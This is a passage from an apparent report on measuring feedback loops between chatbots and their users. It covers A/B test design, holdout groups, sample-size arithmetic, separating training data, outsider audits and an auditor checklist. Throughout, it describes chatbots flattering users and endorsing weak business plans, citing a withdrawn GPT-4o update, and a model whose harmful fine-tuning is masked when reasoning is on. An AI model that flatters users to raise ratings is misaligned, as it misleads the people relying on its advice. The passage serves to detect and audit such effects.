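Some of these measures address the loop only weakly. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, labelling a reply as AI-written did not reduce its influence. A reminder after three hours comes too late for a user who has many short conversations. An early draft of the bill would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and other features that encourage people to keep chatting. The final law leaves companies free to train on the ratings and return visits of users who have grown attached.

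The duties towards minors also give companies an incentive not to check ages, because a company that doesn't check knows of fewer minors. The legislature may not have wanted this. OpenAI's age prediction works against it, but also gives teenagers a reason to write like adults, and their conversations could then be recorded as adults' conversations.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. An increase could mean that more users are in distress, that detection has improved or that the chatbot has gained users. To judge whether the law helps, the state would also need to know how many people use these chatbots and what happens to users after they are referred.

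## Testing an update for effects that return through its users

California's count of referrals will have no comparison group, so nobody will know what would have happened to the same users without the chatbot. A provider can create a comparison group by randomly assigning users to two versions of a model in an A/B test. But to find a feedback loop, the provider has to change how long the usual test runs, what it measures and which data each version trains on.

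### What an ordinary A/B test misses

Most tests end too early to detect effects that return through users. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of experts from 15 online platforms, where a typical test lasts between three days and three months. If a provider retrains its model twice a year, such a test will usually end before the model has been trained on anything users did during the test.

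Short tests usually point in the right direction. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months. But the exceptions often involve the quality of content. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classed as trashy, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook switched off some quality rules, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. Most measures of their activity were higher after a month but lower after two years. Flattery may work like clickbait, since people enjoy it at first, but none of these examples involves a chatbot.

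The model can influence the usual measures, such as ratings and return visits. These measures favoured the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* points out that developers treat users' preferences as independent of the model, even though the model may have shaped them. A longer test doesn't fix this, because it gives users more time to get used to the version they have.

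The third problem is that both groups usually supply data to the same training runs. Suppose a provider adds a reward signal that makes its model endorse 2 more weak business plans in every 100. Users' ratings return to training with a feedback strength of 0.6, so the percentage of weak plans that each new version endorses is

next share = 20 + 0.6 × share in the training data (+ 2 with the new signal)

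Without the signal, the model stays at 50%. If everyone used the version with the signal, it would settle at 22/(1 − 0.6) = 55%, so the full effect is 5 percentage points.

| Version since the change | Difference, shared training data | Difference, separate training data |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Third | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| Fifth | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| Eventually | 2.0 | 5.0 |

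With shared data, the test never measures more than the 2 points that the signal adds directly, however long it runs. The model without the signal also gets worse. If each version has half of the users, that model's share rises from 50% to 51.5%.

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. In the worst case they simulated, an ordinary test overstated how often users took up an algorithm's recommendations by a factor of nearly ten. They also examined a real test in which a large recommender system promoted recent content in a quarter of countries. Consumption of recent content rose in other countries whose tastes overlapped with those of the countries where it was promoted. This before-and-after comparison isn't conclusive, but the rise is what one would expect if training data had carried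 the effect across countries.

### The procedure

A provider that suspects a loop like the one in the bakery example could test its next update in six steps.

1. State the suspected loop. The provider writes down each link, its delay and the result that would count against it. Here, it expects the gap between the versions to grow from 2 points to more than 3 by the second version, and will drop the idea if the gap stays at 2.
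2. Keep a group on the old model. This holdout group needs the old system prompt, document collection and memory settings as well as the old weights. Urgent security fixes should go to everyone, with the date on record.
3. Freeze a human-written test set. Before the release, the provider collects 1,600 flawed business plans that people wrote without a chatbot, and accountants identify the flaw in each. It keeps the plans out of all training data and adds sound plans, so that a model can't pass by criticising everything.
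4. Choose outcomes that the model can't easily inflate. Examples are whether the business is still open after a year, and whether an accountant who doesn't know which version gave the advice considers it sound. Sigerson and colleagues warn that even a good measure can fail once a team aims for it. Use on the seventh day may predict later use until someone sends every user a notification every seven days.
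5. Follow users for long enough. With a feedback strength of 0.6 and a new version every six months, 78% of the full effect is visible in the third version, after a year, and 92% in the fifth, after two. The provider must also follow people who leave. If users quit after criticism, those who remain will look more satisfied than the group really was.
6. Set stopping conditions before release. The provider might withdraw the update if it endorses at least 5 more flawed plans in 100 than the old model does, whatever its ratings.

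The more often the provider checks the stopping conditions, the higher the risk of a false alarm. If the provider looks at the accumulating data ten times and uses the usual 5% significance level each time, a harmless update has about a 19% chance of failing at least once. A level of 0.5% per look keeps that chance below 5%. When the possible harm is serious, the provider may reasonably accept the higher risk of false alarms.

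Simulated users are cheaper than people and can help a provider prepare such a test, but they can't replace the people in it. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) concludes that results from simulated users can only be assumed correct, and that nobody can verify this assumption for a truly new change.

### Checking the test set itself

A model's score on a frozen test set varies by chance. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) therefore starts by comparing a model with itself. Any difference between two samples of answers from the same model is noise, so a difference between versions has to be larger than that to count as a change. Kaplan then fine-tuned models on medical advice with a known share of harmful answers to learn how small a change he could detect with his questions. When a test finds nothing, he reports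 how large a change it could have missed.

Most of the noise came from the models, not the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge would have. Rewordings of one question don't count as separate questions, because their answers tend to agree. An average over all topics can also hide a change. In a trial run with seven kinds of behaviour, two clearly shifted but the overall score did not move.

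Kaplan also found that a model's settings can hide a change in its behavior. With reasoning on, one of his two small models gave answers that looked unaffected even when three quarters of its training examples were harmful. With reasoning off, it got steadily worse as the share of harmful examples increased. A provider that lets customers shorten or disable reasoning should test its update with reasoning on and off.

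### How many users the test needs

Suppose that 10% of people who ask the old model about a business plan later regret following its advice, and the provider wants to detect a rise to 11%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size. A common rule of thumb for the number of users in each group is

16 × p × (1 − p) / difference²

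where p is the starting rate. This gives 16 × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01² = 14,400 users per group. (A fuller formula gives about 14,700.) If only 40% of people answer the follow-up survey, the provider has to invite 36,000 per group. The same rule gives the 1,600 flawed plans in the test set, for a rise from 50% to 55%.

The holdout group can be smaller if the other group is very large. Comparing about 7,200 users on the old model with millions on the new one gives the same precision as comparing two groups of 14,400.

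The numbers increase when users come in teams. Colleagues share documents and habits, so 50 people from one office provide less information than 50 strangers. If the correlation within teams is 0.02 and whole teams get one version or the other, the provider must multiply the sample by

1 + (50 − 1) × 0.02 = 1.98

which makes about 28,500 users per group, or 570 teams.

The provider should still randomise teams if an answer to one member can reach another. At the garden-tool retailer, all support employees read the same help pages. If half of them had a new assistant, its saved replies would soon appear in the old assistant's answers too. Randomising individuals is better when the effect stays within one person's chats and memory. Randomising regions makes sense when the effect travels through local news, forums or word of mouth, but it greatly reduces the effective sample size. With the same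 correlation of 0.02, a group of 20 regions gives at most as much precision as 20/0.02 = 1,000 independent users, however many people live there. Such a test could reliably detect a rise of about 4 points but not of 1.

### Keeping the training data apart

Randomising users doesn't separate the groups if their ratings go into the same training run. The simplest remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data. Brennan and colleagues warn that this can create a new bias, because each version has less data and this may affect one more than the other. The problem is worse when the groups differ in size. A provider with 7,200 users on one version and millions on the other should therefore draw equal amounts of feedback from each group.

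*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) describes a method that keeps all the data but changes how much each example counts. Suppose two versions have equal numbers of users, and 60% of conversations with the new version contain praise, compared with 40% for the old one. Praise then appears in 50% of the pooled conversations. To train the new version, the provider gives conversations with praise a weight of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and the others 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Conversations with praise then make up 60% of the weighted data, as if everyone had used the new version. To train the old version, the provider swaps the two weights.

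This worked well in Si's simulations of video recommendations. It is harder with chatbots, because versions differ in far more than how much they praise users, and a second model has to estimate the probability that a conversation came from each version. Brennan and colleagues doubt that companies can easily estimate these probabilities even for recommendations.

### Separating the links

With separate data, the provider can see whether the gap between versions grows, but something other than users' feedback could cause the growth. The provider can check whether feedback is the cause by retraining the same versions on different feedback. For example, the version with the new reward signal might now endorse 60% of weak plans and the version without it 50%.

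| Feedback used in retraining | Gap afterwards, in points |
|---|---|
| None, only older data | 2 |
| Each version's own | 8 |
| Shuffled at random between the versions | 2 |
| Swapped, so that each gets the other's | −4 |

The first two rows separate the signal's direct effect of 2 points from the 6 points that came through users. A 10-point difference between the deployed versions therefore led to a 6-point effect through users. This is a feedback strength of 0.6, which the provider can compare with the two-step estimate. The version without new feedback should get the same amount of older data, or the comparison will mix the loop's effect with the benefit of more data.

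The last two rows test whether the source of the ratings matters. If fresh ratings made any model more agreeable, shuffling them would leave both versions more agreeable but would not change which one received more praise from its users. Törnberg and colleagues also used shuffling this way in their simulated market. Some training methods, such as the one Cursor uses for its Tab model, need reactions to the exact version they are updating. A provider using such a method can instead train a reward model on each group's ratings and swap the reward models.

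The test can also show which link is stronger. If praise makes up 8 points more of the approved answers in one group than in the other, users have passed on 0.8 of the original 10-point difference, and training has passed on 0.75 of that (6 of the 8 points). Halving either link halves the feedback strength from 0.6 to 0.3, so the provider can choose the cheaper change and rerun the test to check that it worked.

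Two training runs on identical data can produce noticeably different models. With only one run per version, the table can't distinguish this variation from an effect of feedback, even with thousands of users. The provider should train each version at least twice, and more times if the copies give different results.

### Reaching stability with few deployments

Each round of such a test requires deploying a new model to real users, so providers benefit from needing fewer rounds. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* gives a procedure for limiting the number of rounds. Each round deploys a model, uses the resulting data to measure which changes to the weights would reduce the loss, and rules out roughly half of the remaining candidates on that basis. After enough rounds, the procedure calculates how often to use each model it has tried, which produces a stable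 random mixture like the one for the beach forecast.

The number of deployments is roughly

d × log(1/ε)

where d is the number of adjustable weights and ε is how far from stable the result may be. For ten weights and ε = 0.001, this is about 70, if we ignore constants and smaller factors. The earlier guarantee by Farina and Perdomo needs on the order of 1/ε² deployments for the same kind of loss, or a million. When ε is small, no method can do much better than the new procedure in the worst case.

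Like the earlier guarantee, the new one holds however people respond to a given model, even if their responses jump suddenly. But both assume a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, which language models don't have. The new paper describes a non-convex problem in which every mixture misses stability by at least 0.25. Model size is another obstacle, because the formula gives billions of deployments for a model with billions of weights. A provider could apply the idea to a few settings, such as the weights of its reward signals, but the guarantee would hold only if the loss were convex in those settings.

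The faster procedure, which needs few deployments, also assumes that people respond only to the current model. Farina and Perdomo's slower method allows for responses to the whole history of models and for several companies influencing the same people. If a model's influence on people is weak enough to meet the 2020 condition for retraining, or is exactly at its limit (ρ = 1), the provider can get one stable model by averaging the weights of the models in the faster procedure's mixture.

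A model that has stopped changing from one retraining to the next can still be bad. Farina and Perdomo cite cases in which the stable solution has the highest possible loss. So an auditor who finds that the loop has settled still has to measure how good the resulting model is.

### What outsiders can do

Researchers without access to company data can still randomise what people see. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people who installed a browser extension for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed the AI-written summaries from Google's results and moved the other results up. Participants generally didn't recognise what had changed. On searches that would show a summary, people clicked through to 0.61 websites per search without the summary and 0.38 with it. Their satisfaction was about the same, so a survey alone would have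 missed a large change in behaviour. If fewer visits lead publishers to write less, later summaries will have less to draw on, but the experiment did not measure that link.

Another group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode for every search. Many dropped out, and some tried to get around the extension, so those who stayed were no longer a random group. Studies of chatbots would face the same problem if they forced people to use a version they disliked.

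Outsiders can also put the same questions to a model on different dates. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked models from five providers whether to invest in start-ups that differed only in their founders. He made 248,400 requests in three waves over 13 months. A year after the first wave, providers had retired two of its four models, and a third was no longer available by the same route. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. The preference appeared in every model and every wave, so an old audit could still show the correct direction of a bias but misstate its size.

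Checking a model more often makes it easier to date a change. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 services through which software developers access models. In each check, the researchers requested the probabilities of a single token, a short piece of text. They found 37 suspected changes in just over four months. The method is cheap but doesn't show whether a change affected anything users care about. To test that, an outsider needs a fixed set of questions and a record of the exact version and date. *The Moving Target* (2026) reports that scores on 200 fixed questions moved by 6 to 9 percentage points on average between successive releases of open models, and recommends repeating an audit for each new release.

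Donated chat logs can show how the same person and the model change together. Under the European Union's data protection law, people can request their ChatGPT history, including the model used and the answers they rated. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) obtained 825,000 exchanges from 300 people this way. The share of conversations in which someone followed a suggestion from the model rose from about 11% to almost 50%. The cause of the rise isn't clear from the logs, because the model made suggestions more prominently after GPT-4o came out and people also brought new kinds of problems to it. A browser extension that hid the suggestions from a random half of users could separate these explanations.

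Most people don't donate their data. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 participants completed the study and shared their history. People who donate can also differ from those who don't in ways that matter to the research. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that users of the companion service Character.AI were more likely to donate if they were single or disclosed more about themselves, and less likely if their well-being was high. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured. Recruiting more widely helps with another gap, the lack of data from some countries. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) draws on 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, which earlier privacy research had mostly neglected.

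With these methods, outsiders can show that a model changed its users and that the model itself later changed. They can't show that the users' data caused the later change, because only the provider knows what the model was trained on.

### Signs that a loop is doing harm

Tests before release will miss some loops, so the provider has to keep watching for warning signs afterward. Each sign could also have a harmless explanation.

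| Sign | How to check | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings rise while accuracy falls | Plot both by month for the same kinds of question, with accuracy from outside records | Users have moved on to harder questions |
| Answers grow more alike | Put the same 500 open questions to each version and count the different recommendations | The new version makes fewer odd mistakes |
| Users' prompts grow more alike | Compare messages from the same people over time | A new feature offers ready-made prompts |
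| Old test sets stop predicting complaints | Rank topics by test score and by complaint rate, and compare the two lists every quarter | The company has changed its complaint form |

The trend in prompts is the hardest to interpret, as the mixed results from WildChat showed. The last sign can appear while test scores are still high. Suppose a model's worst topics on the test used to be the ones that customers complained about most, and a year later the two lists don't overlap. The model may have learned the test questions, or people may now use it for things the test doesn't cover. Either way, the provider needs new human-written questions, and should keep the old ones so it can still compare versions.

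### A checklist for an auditor

The auditor should ask for a document or a log at each point, because a verbal assurance is impossible to check later.

1. **Paths.** Get one complete request as the software sent it, and a map of every path from an answer back to an input.
2. **Prediction.** Find the dated statement of the suspected loop and of the result that would count against it.
3. **Holdout group.** Confirm from logs that its weights, system prompt, documents and memory settings stayed the same.
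4. **Assignment.** Check that chance decided who got which version, and that people who share documents were in the same group.
5. **Sample size.** Recalculate it from the smallest harm that would matter, allowing for teams and missing replies.
6. **Training data.** Trace 30 randomly chosen ratings to the training runs that used them. If one in ten went to the wrong version, this will reveal it 96% of the time.
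7. **Test set.** Ask who wrote it, when, and whether any model has trained on it. Ask also how much a model's score differs from its own score on a second run.
8. **Outcomes.** Look for at least one that doesn't depend on the user's approval.
9. **Duration.** Compare the length of the test with the delay around the loop, and make sure the results include people who left.
10. **Links.** Compare versions trained with and without the new user data, with at least two training runs of each.
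11. **Stopping conditions.** Check that they are older than the release, and find out who has the authority to withdraw the update.
12. **Repair.** If the provider has changed something to weaken a loop, repeat the same test on the repaired system.
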